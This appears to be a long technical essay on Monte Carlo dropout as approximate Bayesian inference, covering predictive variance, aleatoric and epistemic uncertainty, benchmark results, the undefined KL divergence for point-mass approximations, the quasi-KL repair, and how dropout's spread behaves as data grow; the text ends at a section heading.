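Suppose three hidden units contribute 2, 1 and −1 to a single output. Each contribution is the unit's activation times its outgoing weight. If dropout keeps each unit with probability 0.5, all eight masks are equally likely.

| Mask | Output | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 |
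| 1 0 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 1 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 1 |

The outputs add up to 8, so their mean is 1. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 12, so the variance is 1.5. If the noise variance $1/\tau$ is 0.5, the total predictive variance is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.4.

A formula gives the same numbers without the list. Write $a_k$ for the contribution of unit $k$ and $z_k$ for its entry in the mask. The output is $\sum_k z_k a_k$, each $z_k$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, and the entries are independent, so

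$$\text{mean} = p\sum_k a_k = 0.5 \times 2 = 1, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)\sum_k a_k^2 = 0.25 \times 6 = 1.5 .$$

Contributions that cancel in the mean still add to the variance, because the variance depends on their squares. Adding two units that contribute 3 and −3 would leave the prediction at 1 but raise the variance from 1.5 to 6.

The ordinary scaled pass also gives 1, because this output is a weighted sum of the mask entries. But if the sum goes through a ReLU, the −1 in the table becomes 0, which raises the average over the masks to 1.125, while the scaled pass still gives 1.

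In trained networks, the size of this discrepancy depends on the architecture. Seoh found that the two predictions were almost the same for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, but differed more for one with the S-shaped tanh nonlinearity. In *Uncertainty Quality*, a thesis chapter, Gal reports a much larger difference for LeNet, a small convolutional network, with dropout after every layer. The scaled pass classified badly on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Averaging 50 random passes through the same trained weights gave the lowest error of all the variants tested. Gal suspects that the pooling layers cause the difference because they are nonlinear.

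The gains were smaller for established image classifiers with their usual dropout layers. The largest was on CIFAR-10 with extra, altered training images, where averaging 100 random passes gave an error of 7.71%, compared with 7.95% for the scaled pass. On ImageNet, averaging brought no improvement. Since the scaled pass often predicts nearly as well, the main reason to use random passes is the uncertainty they provide.

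### How many passes are enough?

The mean of $T$ passes is a random estimate with standard error $\sqrt{v/T}$, where $v$ is the true variance of the passes. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many passes. In the three-unit example, the standard error is 0.39 after ten passes, 0.12 after a hundred and 0.04 after a thousand.

The variance is harder to estimate than the mean. In this example, the variance estimate is typically off by about 10% with a hundred passes and by about a third with ten. Dividing by $T$ instead of $T-1$ in the formula also makes the estimate 10% too low on average when $T$ is 10. More passes remove only this sampling error. The estimate converges to the variance that $q$ implies, whether or not that is a good measure of the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data.

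Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found 10 enough for a reasonable picture. In the CIFAR-10 test above, averaging beat the scaled pass by more than one standard deviation within 20 passes.

Gal and Ghahramani also argued that the passes can run in parallel, so a prediction takes no longer than usual. This holds only if the hardware can run them all at once. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, used DenseNet, a deep image network, with dropout throughout. Memory limits often made 50 passes take 50 times as long as one, or about 7.5 seconds per image instead of 150 milliseconds. If only the last few layers have dropout, the earlier layers need to run only once, so the repeated passes add little computation.

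Formulas like the one for three units can sometimes replace sampling. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) approximates the mean and variance in a single pass. On the Boston Housing data described below, the method had almost the same accuracy as repeated passes and cut test time from 2.51 seconds to 0.04.

### Letting the network predict its own noise

A constant noise variance suits some problems badly. In estimating distances from a photograph, for example, a textured scene with clear perspective lines contains much more information than a blank wall. Kendall and Gal therefore gave the network a second output, $s$, the logarithm of the noise variance at that input. The loss for one example becomes

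$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y-\hat{y})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s ,$$

which is the negative Gaussian log-likelihood without its constant. Training needs no labels for the noise. An error of 3 costs 4.5 if the predicted variance is 1, but only 1.6 if it is 9. Predicting a high variance everywhere doesn't pay, because the second term then adds to the loss even where the errors are tiny. For inputs with a mean squared error of $r^2$, the best value of $e^s$ is $r^2$.

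At prediction time, each pass gives both an output $\hat{y}_t$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$. The average noise variance takes the place of $1/\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y^*) \approx \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat{y}_t^{\,2} - \bar{y}^{\,2}\right) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \hat\sigma_t^2 .$$

For classification, Kendall and Gal add Gaussian noise of a predicted size to the raw outputs before the softmax.

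To check whether the two parts behave as their names suggest, they trained the network on a quarter, half and all of Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs with distances measured by laser. The average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the fully trained network on indoor photographs from another data set, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance hardly changed.

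The pattern was less clean when the task was to label each pixel of a street scene. Epistemic variance fell by only about 30% as the training data quadrupled. It was several times higher on indoor photographs than on street scenes, but it rose only slightly there, from 0.0109 to 0.0118, with more street-scene training data. Kendall and Gal also found that either kind of uncertainty, modelled alone, ranked the pixels in much the same order. They suggest that each tends to compensate when the other is not modelled, so the two are less separate in practice than in the formula.

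### Classification

For a classifier, MC dropout averages the softmax scores of the $T$ passes, giving each class $c$ an average probability $\bar{p}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,c}$. There is no noise variance to add. Three summaries of the uncertainty are common.

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the average probability spreads over the classes:

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_c \bar{p}_c \log \bar{p}_c .$$

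It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. It includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t) .$$

The remaining entropy comes from disagreement between passes and is the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in a classifier. The subtracted part is the aleatoric uncertainty.

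The variation ratio is the fraction of passes whose label differs from the most frequent label, where each pass's label is drawn at random according to its class scores. With many passes, this approaches $1 - \max_c \bar{p}_c$, where $\bar{p}_c$ is the mean score for class $c$ across passes.

Two inputs can have the same average probability even if the individual passes vary much more on one than on the other. In a two-class problem, suppose every pass on input A gives the first class a probability of 0.6. On input B, half the passes give 0.9 and half give 0.3. The summaries below use base-2 logarithms.

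| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the first class | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average entropy of the passes | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.30 |
| Variation ratio | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Only mutual information distinguishes the inputs. For input A, the sampled networks all give probabilities near 50%, so more training data may not help. For input B, their predictions differ, and labeling a similar example could resolve the difference. Someone deciding whether to trust a prediction may care mostly about total uncertainty, which predictive entropy measures. Mutual information is better for choosing which examples to label next.

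Some software computes the variation ratio from the top-scoring label of each pass instead of a sampled one. This gives 0 for input A and 0.5 for input B, so it behaves more like a measure of disagreement between passes. The estimated mutual information is always zero with a single pass and tends to be too low with few passes.

### Ten regression data sets

To compare methods, one needs a score that takes account of both the prediction and its stated uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani used the predictive log-likelihood, the log of the probability density that the model assigns to the true outcome $y$. For a single output, MC dropout estimates it as

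$$\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2\pi}}\;e^{-\frac{\tau}{2}(y-\hat{y}_t)^2}\right).$$

A higher score is better, and both overconfidence and excessive caution lower it. If the predictive distribution is Gaussian and the prediction is off by 3, the score is −5.4 with a standard deviation of 1, −2.5 with a standard deviation of 3, and −3.3 with a standard deviation of 10.

The test followed the set-up in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015). It used ten regression data sets, ranging from 308 examples of yacht resistance to 515,345 songs whose release year the network had to predict. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest data sets. Gal and Ghahramani used drop rates of 0.05 and 0.005, chose the $\tau$ that gave the highest log-likelihood on validation data,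 and averaged most results over 20 random splits into training and test data.

MC dropout had a better log-likelihood on all ten data sets than two methods that give each weight its own Gaussian. One is an earlier form of variational inference by Alex Graves, and the other is probabilistic backpropagation, which uses a different approximation called expectation propagation. MC dropout's lead over probabilistic backpropagation was modest, between 0.015 and 0.12. It also had the lowest or joint lowest root mean squared error (RMSE) on every data set except the one on yachts.

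Gal and Ghahramani ran the experiment on Boston Housing, a set of 506 house-price records, both with and without dropout, so the results help to show where the gains came from.

| Method on Boston Housing | RMSE | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference (Graves) | 4.32 | −2.90 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 3.01 | −2.57 |
| Same network as below, no dropout | 3.07 | −2.59 |
| MC dropout | 2.97 | −2.46 |
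| MC dropout, ten times more training | 2.80 | −2.39 |

A network with a constant noise variance and no uncertainty about its weights beats Graves's variational method by 0.31 in log-likelihood and nearly matches probabilistic backpropagation. Adding dropout improves the log-likelihood by a further 0.13. So about 70% of MC dropout's advantage over Graves's method comes from an ordinary network with a well-chosen noise level, but its smaller lead over probabilistic backpropagation depends on dropout.

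Even the 0.13 combines the effect of the spread of the passes with the effect of dropout on the trained weights, and hence on the predictions. The fall in RMSE from 3.07 to 2.97 would by itself add about 0.03 if the noise level were adjusted to match. The other 0.10 may reflect uncertainty that varies usefully from input to input, or just a better value of $\tau$. A Gaussian with a constant standard deviation of 2.97 would score roughly −2.51, close to MC dropout's −2.46, so variation in the uncertainty can explain little of the gain.

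The low drop rates support the same conclusion. At a drop rate of 0.005, 78% of passes drop none of the 50 hidden units. The factor $p(1-p)$ is then about 0.005, compared with 0.25 at a drop rate of one half, so the same contributions produce a fiftieth of the variance. Gal and Ghahramani conclude from the Boston run that dropout "significantly affects" both scores. That is too strong for the RMSE, because the difference of 0.10 is about half the standard error of 0.19 they report for dropout.

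Training time matters about as much as the choice of method. Training ten times longer improved the Boston score by 0.07. On a data set on building energy efficiency, it improved the log-likelihood from −1.99 to −1.72, a gain several times MC dropout's original lead there. Results from later comparisons on these data sets conflict. In *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018) found that MC dropout matched or beat several supposedly better methods once it had equal training. In *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019), a mean-field Gaussian scored higher than MC dropout on most of the data sets.

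### Extrapolation, a rotated digit and a learning agent

The benchmark provides little evidence about how the spread behaves away from the training data, because its test examples come from the same source as the training examples. Gal and Ghahramani examined this behavior using about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of the record, then used them to predict values well beyond it. The assumed noise was tiny ($\tau = 10^5$), so almost all the predictive variance came from the dropout masks.

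No network continued the yearly cycle. At a distant point, the scaled pass gave a clearly wrong value with no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout's average was also wrong, but with ReLU units its spread widened with distance from the data, much as in a Gaussian process. With tanh units the spread stayed bounded, and was visible only when plotted at eight standard deviations. Whether the spread signals a distant point therefore depends on the nonlinearity as well as on dropout.

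The results were less encouraging in a companion test on solar irradiance, in which Gal and Ghahramani removed stretches from the middle of the record and had the network fill them in. They describe the dropout model as overconfident there, and Gal writes in his thesis that it underestimated the uncertainty considerably.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* tests classification with a LeNet trained on MNIST, using a drop rate of 0.5 before the last layer. The network was shown twelve images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the one before. It labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. Over 100 random passes, the softmax scores for the middle images ranged across almost the whole interval from 0 to 1, which suggests that a person should check those labels. The test covers one digit in one network, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't measure how often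 a wide spread would correctly warn of a wrong label.

The last experiment used dropout to guide exploration in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. A simulated agent with nine simple eyes moved around a flat world, gaining reward for reaching red circles and losing it for reaching green ones. A network estimated the value of each of its five actions. The standard agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. The dropout agent ran one random pass per step, with a drop rate of 0.1, and took the action with the highest estimate in that pass. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which explores more when the estimates are uncertain.

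After an initial period of random moves, the dropout agent's average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for the standard agent. Its improvement seemed to stop after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attributed to its continued random choices. The early lead was partly due to the standard agent's settings, because that agent began with almost entirely random actions and gradually reduced their share over 200,000 steps. The experiment is evidence that random masks can produce useful variety in behaviour, but it didn't test whether the amount of variety matched the agent's actual uncertainty.

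## What goes wrong when the approximation is made of point masses?

The derivation of dropout training puts a little Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, around each value that a row of weights can take, but working implementations add none. Every random pass uses one of a finite number of weight settings, one for each mask, so the approximate posterior $q$ consists entirely of point masses. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, showed that the KL divergence that training is supposed to minimise is then undefined. Le Folgoc and colleagues object that the positions of the points come from the masks and have little to do with the posterior. This is a more serious problem than the undefined divergence, which can mostly be repaired.

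### Why the KL divergence is undefined

In a network with only two weights, every setting of the weights is a point in a plane. A Gaussian prior spreads its probability smoothly over the whole plane. If a second distribution lies entirely on one diagonal line, it gives that line probability one, but the prior gives it probability zero because a line has no area.

The KL divergence from $q$ to $p$ averages $\log(q/p)$ over draws from $q$. Here every draw lands in a set that has probability zero under $p$, so the ratio has no finite value. The divergence is defined only if $q$ gives probability zero to every set that has probability zero under $p$, a condition called absolute continuity. Dropout's point masses violate this condition even more clearly than the line does. Using the exact posterior as $p$ doesn't fix the problem, because multiplying a smooth prior by a likelihood doesn't put positive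 probability on any single point.

Some authors call the divergence undefined in this case. Others set it to infinity by convention, as Xu, He and Moka do in *Beyond Global Divergences* (2026). Under that convention, every choice of trained weights has an infinite divergence and an ELBO of minus infinity. Either way, neither quantity can be used to tell good weights from bad ones. Some accounts still omit this problem. For example, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey from July 2026, describes MC dropout as variational inference with random binary masks multiplied by point-estimated weights, which is the form that causes the problem.

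### Added noise and a discretised prior

Gal and Ghahramani avoid the problem by keeping $\sigma$ slightly above zero, which makes the divergence finite. But its size depends heavily on $\sigma$, which nobody uses in practice. With a length-scale of 1, the noise adds a penalty of 1.8 per weight at $\sigma = 0.1$, 6.4 at $\sigma = 0.001$ and 13.3 at $\sigma = 10^{-6}$. Each tenfold reduction in $\sigma$ adds another 2.3. These penalties don't depend on the trained weights $m$, so leaving them out doesn't change training.

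In his thesis, Gal instead uses the discrete prior mentioned earlier, which restricts the weights to a finite grid, like the limited-precision numbers that a computer stores. Dropout's points then have positive prior probability and the divergence exists. For a row of $d$ weights and a grid with spacing $\delta$, it is approximately

$$\frac{p\,l^2}{2}\|m\|^2 + d\log\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{l\,\delta} + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

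Gal points out that the terms in $\sigma$ have gone, and concludes that the bound is tighter. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the grid spacing $\delta$ now has the same effect that $\sigma$ had. Making the grid ten times finer adds 2.3 per weight, just as making $\sigma$ ten times smaller did.

The grid also creates a problem for training, because gradient descent needs weights that can move continuously. Gal embeds the grid in a continuous space for the optimisation but doesn't specify how. Hron and colleagues warn that the argument could become circular, since defining the embedding as whichever one gives the dropout loss would assume the result.

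### The quasi-KL divergence

Theorem 4 of Hron and colleagues puts both repairs on a firmer footing. They let the noise shrink to zero, or the grid become ever finer, and subtract a constant that grows without limit. What remains converges, and under fairly mild conditions it converges to the same quantity in both cases. For added noise and a network with $P$ weights, the constant is

$$s = -\frac{P}{2}\log\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big).$$

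For the grid, the constant is $-P\log\delta$, so the two repairs give the same constant when the grid spacing is about 4.1 times $\sigma$. The constant depends on neither the trained weights nor the prior, so subtracting it leaves the ranking of all candidate weights unchanged.

Write $\pi(\omega)$ for the density of the exact posterior and $S$ for the finite set of points on which $q$ sits. The limit is what Hron and colleagues call the quasi-KL divergence:

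$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{\omega \in S} q(\omega)\log\frac{q(\omega)}{\pi(\omega)} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_S) - \log \sum_{\omega\in S}\pi(\omega).$$

Here $\pi_S$ is the posterior restricted to the points in $S$ and rescaled to sum to one. The first term on the right is small when $q$ divides its probability among the points in the same proportions as the posterior density. The second is small when the points lie where that density is high. Without the second term, the points could drift to very improbable weights as long as $q$ still matched the posterior's relative proportions.

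The formula resembles the ordinary KL divergence, but it divides a probability by a density, so its value depends on the units of measurement and can be negative. Rescaling one weight by a factor of ten changes the value by 2.3.

Despite this, minimising it can give sensible results. Hron and colleagues consider approximating a Gaussian posterior by a Gaussian confined to a line or a plane. The best approximation keeps the directions in which the posterior varies most, as principal component analysis does. In the earlier example of two weights with a correlation of 0.9, the best line runs along the long diagonal of the ellipse and gives each weight a variance of 0.95. This is much closer to the true value of 1 than the 0.19 given by the best mean-field Gaussian, even though the line's KL divergence from the posterior is undefined and the mean-field Gaussian's is finite. However, the line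 treats the difference between the two weights as known exactly, when that difference has a true variance of 0.2.

### What survives and what is lost

The gradients of dropout training are unchanged. Differentiating the quasi-KL divergence with respect to $m$ gives the usual gradient from the data and a term $p\,l^2 m$ from the prior, which is weight decay. For dropout the gradients are already identical, although in general the minimum of a limit needn't be the limit of the minima. The new proof also drops two assumptions that Gal's version made, that the differences between the centres are Gaussian and that $\|m\|^2$ grows with the width of the network. Hron and colleagues note that modern networks are initialised so that $\|m\|^2$ stays roughly constant at any width. Practitioners can therefore train as before and describe the result as the minimum of a quasi-KL divergence.

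With the quasi-KL, the ELBO is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log evidence. An ordinary ELBO never exceeds $\log p(Y \mid X)$, so people often choose the prior that gives the highest ELBO. To get the upper limit for the quasi-KL version, we sum the likelihood times the prior density over the points in $S$, instead of integrating over all weights, and take the log. A prior can raise this sum by having a very high density at a few of those points, whether or not it explains the data well.

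Suppose a network has 700 weights and 500 training examples, and we keep $\sigma = 0.001$. If a good fit requires weights whose average square under $q$ is 0.01, the best length-scale is 10 and the KL penalty is about 4.6 per weight, or 3,200 in all. If we instead set every weight to zero and the length-scale to 1,000, the prior coincides with the weight noise around zero and the penalty vanishes. The network then predicts the mean output everywhere, which lowers the log-likelihood by about 2,000 if the outputs have three times the standard deviation of the observation noise. The ELBO is therefore higher for the network that ignores its inputs.

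Gal recognised this danger and showed that, for any fixed amount of data, a small enough $\sigma$ makes the ELBO favour a model that ignores the data. The discretised prior doesn't remove the danger. With a grid spacing of $10^{-6}$, the well-fitting network in the example would incur a penalty of about 13 per weight, and the network of zeros would still incur none. Gal recommends choosing the length-scale by its performance on validation data. Hron and colleagues suggest that the missing bound explains why such tuning has usually been necessary.

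The same looseness affects the choice of keep probability. Gal and Mark van der Wilk trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units on 5,000 examples, using several drop rates, and compared the ELBO with the log-likelihood on test data. With the noise precision $\tau$ set to 50, the two rose together. With $\tau = 10$, a drop rate of 0.5 had a higher ELBO than no dropout but a lower test log-likelihood. The ELBO was below −21,000 per training example in all these runs, while the test log-likelihood ranged from about −0.4 to −2.6 per example. Summed over the training examples and divided by the roughly three million weights, the gap is about 34 per weight, as expected for an extremely small $\sigma$. When they repeated the $\tau = 10$ experiment with 50 million examples, the ELBO was around −3 per example and again rose with the test log-likelihood.

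Another way to avoid the undefined divergence is to put the prior on the same restricted set as the approximation. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) write each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and place both the prior and the approximate posterior on those factors. The resulting distribution over the full matrix lies on a set of zero volume, like the line in the plane, but the ELBO is well defined because both distributions are defined on the factors. Even with this restriction, their networks predicted about as well as ensembles of five networks with up to 33 times as many parameters, although the ensembles sometimes had better likelihoods on familiar data.

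### Modes that come from the masks

The objection of Le Folgoc and colleagues would remain even if the mathematics were correct. They consider a network with $P$ weights, each with its own mask entry, as in DropConnect. The $2^P$ masks give $2^P$ points, all determined by a single vector of trained weights. If two weights have trained values of 3 and 1, the points are (3, 1), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are the corners of a rectangle. With $P$ weights, the points are the corners of a $P$-dimensional box, with the trained weights at one corner and the origin at the opposite one.

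Training can stretch this box along its axes, but can't rotate it or move the corner at the origin. The keep probability alone determines each corner's probability. Ordinary dropout masks whole rows, so it has fewer corners ($2$ to the power of the number of units that can be dropped), but the geometry is the same with rows in place of single weights.

Gal and Ghahramani expected the predictive distribution of MC dropout to be "highly multi-modal", meaning that it has many separate peaks. These peaks are no evidence that dropout has found different explanations of the data, because dropout has many peaks even when the posterior has only one. The posterior of a large neural network does have many peaks, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes as distinct regions of good weights separated by barriers of high loss. But even when the posterior has just two,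 dropout can place a point mass on each only if every weight has the same value at both peaks or is zero at one of them.

### A regression with ten weights

For the comparison, Le Folgoc and colleagues built a regression problem whose exact posterior has a formula. The true function was a weighted sum of ten evenly spaced bumps (radial basis functions), with weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. The observations had noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and every method was given this value. Each bump has one weight, so masking a weight is the same as masking a unit.

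MC dropout can produce only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ functions in this model, and none of them was the true function. The table gives the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\text{exact}\,\|\,q)$ for each approximation. The Gaussians of rank $r$, for $r$ from 1 to 10, have an independent variance for each weight and also allow correlations along $r$ directions.

| Approximation | Divergence from the exact posterior |
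|---|---|
| Single best setting (MAP) | infinite |
| MC dropout | infinite |
| Mean-field Gaussian | 3.19 |
| Gaussian, rank 1 | 1.70 |
| Gaussian, rank 2 | 3.80 |
| Gaussian, rank 4 | 4.25 |
| Gaussian, rank 10 | 0.84 |

A rank-10 Gaussian can represent the exact posterior, so its divergence of 0.84 must come from imperfect optimisation. The rank-2 and rank-4 Gaussians do worse than the mean-field one, even though they can represent everything it can. This may be partly because the table reports the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that variational inference minimises. The direction makes no difference for point masses, because the divergence is infinite either way.

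### Are predictions a fairer test?

Dropout's point masses miss the true weights, but so would any finite set of points. Even 1,024 settings drawn from the exact posterior would not include the true one, and their divergence from the posterior would also be infinite. Le Folgoc and colleagues say that the Gaussian approximations, unlike dropout, give the true model a non-zero probability, but the number they report for the Gaussians is a density. Under any Gaussian, including the exact posterior, the probability of one exact setting of ten continuous weights is zero.

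Still, drawing more exact samples from the posterior approximates its shape more closely, whereas more dropout passes can only sample from the same 1,024 functions.

An infinite divergence is also a poor guide to prediction quality. Suppose the exact posterior for a single weight is a standard Gaussian and the model predicts $wx$. An approximation that puts half its probability at −1 and half at 1 has an infinite divergence from the posterior, yet the mean and variance of its predictions are exactly right for every $x$. A Gaussian with variance 1 centred on 5 has a divergence of only 12.5, but its mean prediction is off by five posterior standard deviations.

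Some other measures of distance don't help much. Xu and colleagues use a modified divergence that stays finite for point masses, but when applied to the whole space, it has the same value for every approximation made of points, wherever the points are. That value is $1/(1-\alpha)$, for a setting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Comparing distributions over functions instead of weights doesn't automatically solve the problem. According to *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024), the divergence between a neural network's distribution over functions and a Gaussian process prior is also infinite in most relevant cases.

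It makes more sense to compare the predictions directly. The usual reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a computationally intensive method that samples from the posterior by following the slope of its density. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran HMC on an image classifier and compared its class probabilities with those of less intensive methods. A deep ensemble of 50 separately trained networks gave a reasonable approximation, even though it is a finite set of points, while mean-field Gaussians were particularly far off. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) writes the ensemble as an approximate posterior made of point masses. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) instead gives each network a Gaussian as narrow as the computer's precision allows, much like the small-$\sigma$ repair for dropout.

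*Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks* (2022) also found that, of 14 algorithms including MC dropout, deep ensembles came closest to HMC, both in their weights and in the functions they produced. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that accurate predictions don't require a faithful approximation to the posterior, only "multiple point masses in good locations".

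These results address the objection about infinite divergence, but they support dropout only if its points are also in good locations. An ensemble's networks come from separate training runs, which can end up in different regions of good weights, whereas dropout's points are all corners of one box. In the example with a standard Gaussian posterior, dropout training would set $m$ to the posterior mean of zero. Both of dropout's points would then lie at zero, so the estimated uncertainty would be zero. If the posterior were centred on 2 instead, a keep probability of 0.5 would put the points at 0 and 2. Their variance would be correct, but only by coincidence, and their mean would be half the true one, as in the earlier one-weight model. Larger networks can compensate for some of these errors.

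Tests on small networks suggest that the problem doesn't disappear. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared MC dropout with Gaussian processes and a sampled Bayesian neural network on artificial data. Dropout's spread stayed nearly the same across the whole range of inputs, while the other two methods' spread varied with the amount of nearby data. Pooling the passes of several dropout networks, trained from different random starts, gave a pattern more like the other methods'. This would be expected if the problem comes from where the points lie, since each new start adds a new box. So Le Folgoc and colleagues' objection holds up, but the fixed arrangement of the points supports it much better than the infinite divergence does.

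### A changed model with a sparsity-inducing prior

The masks reveal little about the posterior, and Le Folgoc and colleagues prefer to interpret them as part of the model. In this interpretation, each weight has a switch that is on with probability $p$. MC dropout samples the switches from their prior, which induces sparsity by setting some weights to exactly zero.

Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2018), in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, had already worked out this reading in detail. Multiply a Gaussian weight with variance $1/l^2$ by a switch that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The product has the distribution

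$$p\,\mathcal{N}(0,\,1/l^2) + (1-p)\,\delta_0 ,$$

where $\delta_0$ is a point mass at zero. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior and use it to select variables. In dropout, all the weights leading out of a unit share one switch, so the prior selects whole units. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) notes that Kuo and Mallick had used the same construction for linear regression in 1998, in effect defining dropout for that model long before it reached neural networks.

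The link to dropout training uses the same lower bound as Maeda's reading, with the switches kept at their prior. Adding the log of the Gaussian prior on the weights to both sides of this bound introduces weight decay, which Maeda's version lacked. Dropout training therefore maximises a lower bound on the objective that would give the most probable weights after averaging over the switches. This derivation doesn't require a small $\sigma$ or a diverging constant. Its penalty lacks the factor $p$ in Gal and Ghahramani's identity, so at a keep probability of 0.5 the same weight decay implies half their value of $l^2/\tau$.

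In this tidier derivation, the data never influence the switches. Kuo and Mallick wanted to know how probable each variable was after seeing the data, but dropout keeps that probability at whatever the user chose. Gal's thesis shows roughly how updating the switches would change this. Gal starts from a spike-and-slab prior and approximates the data's contribution to each row by a Gaussian. With a length-scale of 1, a prior drop rate of 0.5 and a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, a single weight should be zero with probability 0.86 if the Gaussian is centred on 0.1. The probability falls to 0.10 if the Gaussian is centred on 0.3, and to about 0.00004 if it is centred on 0.5. Standard dropout would switch the weight off half the time in all three cases.

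Treating $p$ as part of the model may also explain the puzzling ELBO results at $\tau = 10$. Changing the drop rate would then change the model, and with it the evidence that the ELBO is supposed to bound, so ELBOs at different drop rates wouldn't be directly comparable. Gal lists this as one of several possible explanations, without settling the question. Nalisnick and colleagues used their version of the model to design new training methods. One weights the random masks unequally, and another also estimates the variances of the network's weights. Both improved on ordinary MC dropout in regression benchmarks.

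## Does the uncertainty shrink as data accumulate?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as training examples accumulate. In standard dropout, the user sets the keep probability, and it stays the same regardless of the number of examples. The spread of the random passes can therefore fall only if the trained weights change in a way that reduces it. A model with a single weight shows that they may instead change in a way that increases it.

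### A single weight

In the model $\hat{y} = wx$ with every input $x = 1$, learning $w$ means estimating a mean from $N$ noisy measurements. If the measurements average 1, and the noise precision $\tau$ and the prior length-scale $l$ are both 1, the exact posterior for $w$ is a Gaussian with mean $N/(N+1)$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N+1}$.

Dropout with a keep probability of 0.9 puts 90% of its probability at the trained value $m$ and 10% at zero. Training gives $m = N/(N+1)$, exactly the posterior mean. The standard deviation of the passes is

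$$m\sqrt{p(1-p)} = 0.3\,\frac{N}{N+1}.$$

| Measurements $N$ | Exact standard deviation | Dropout, $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.302 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.300 |

Dropout's spread rises with more data because the prior has less influence and $m$ moves further from the point at zero. The method is overconfident by almost a factor of five after one measurement, about correct after twelve, and underconfident by a factor of nine after a thousand. At $N = 1{,}000$ its average prediction is also too low, at 0.899 instead of 0.999, an error of more than three posterior standard deviations.

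Dropout's spread also depends on the size of the quantity being estimated. If the measurements averaged 10 instead of 1, dropout's standard deviation at $N = 100$ would be 2.97, while the exact standard deviation would still be 0.100.

A user could instead pick a new drop rate for each amount of data. Matching the exact variance requires a drop rate of about 13% at $N = 10$, 1% at $N = 100$ and 0.1% at $N = 1{,}000$. No rate works at $N = 1$, because the two points are only 0.5 apart and the standard deviation can't exceed 0.25. Even where the variance matches, the distribution has the wrong shape. At $N = 100$, there is a 60% chance that 50 random passes all keep the weight and so give identical outputs, which makes the estimated uncertainty zero.

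### Learning the keep probability

Variational inference offers a way to learn $p$ from the data, by choosing the value that minimises the quasi-KL divergence. In the one-weight model, the solution is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{N^2}{2(N+1)} .$$

The right-hand side is the log ratio of the exact posterior density at $m$ to that at zero, so the learned $p$ divides the probability between the two points according to their posterior densities.

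At $N = 1$ this gives $p = 0.56$ and a standard deviation of 0.248, still well below the exact 0.707. At $N = 10$ it gives $p = 0.99$ and a standard deviation of 0.093, less than a third of the exact value. At $N = 100$ the drop rate is about $3 \times 10^{-22}$ and the standard deviation is practically zero, although the exact value is 0.100.

The learned spread does vanish, but far too quickly. After 100 measurements, the data effectively rule out $w = 0$ but leave $w = 0.95$ quite plausible, and dropout puts no probability near 0.95. Dropout cannot represent a narrow, continuous posterior, because its distribution stays too wide when the keep probability is fixed and collapses when it is learned.

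### The same data in a wider network

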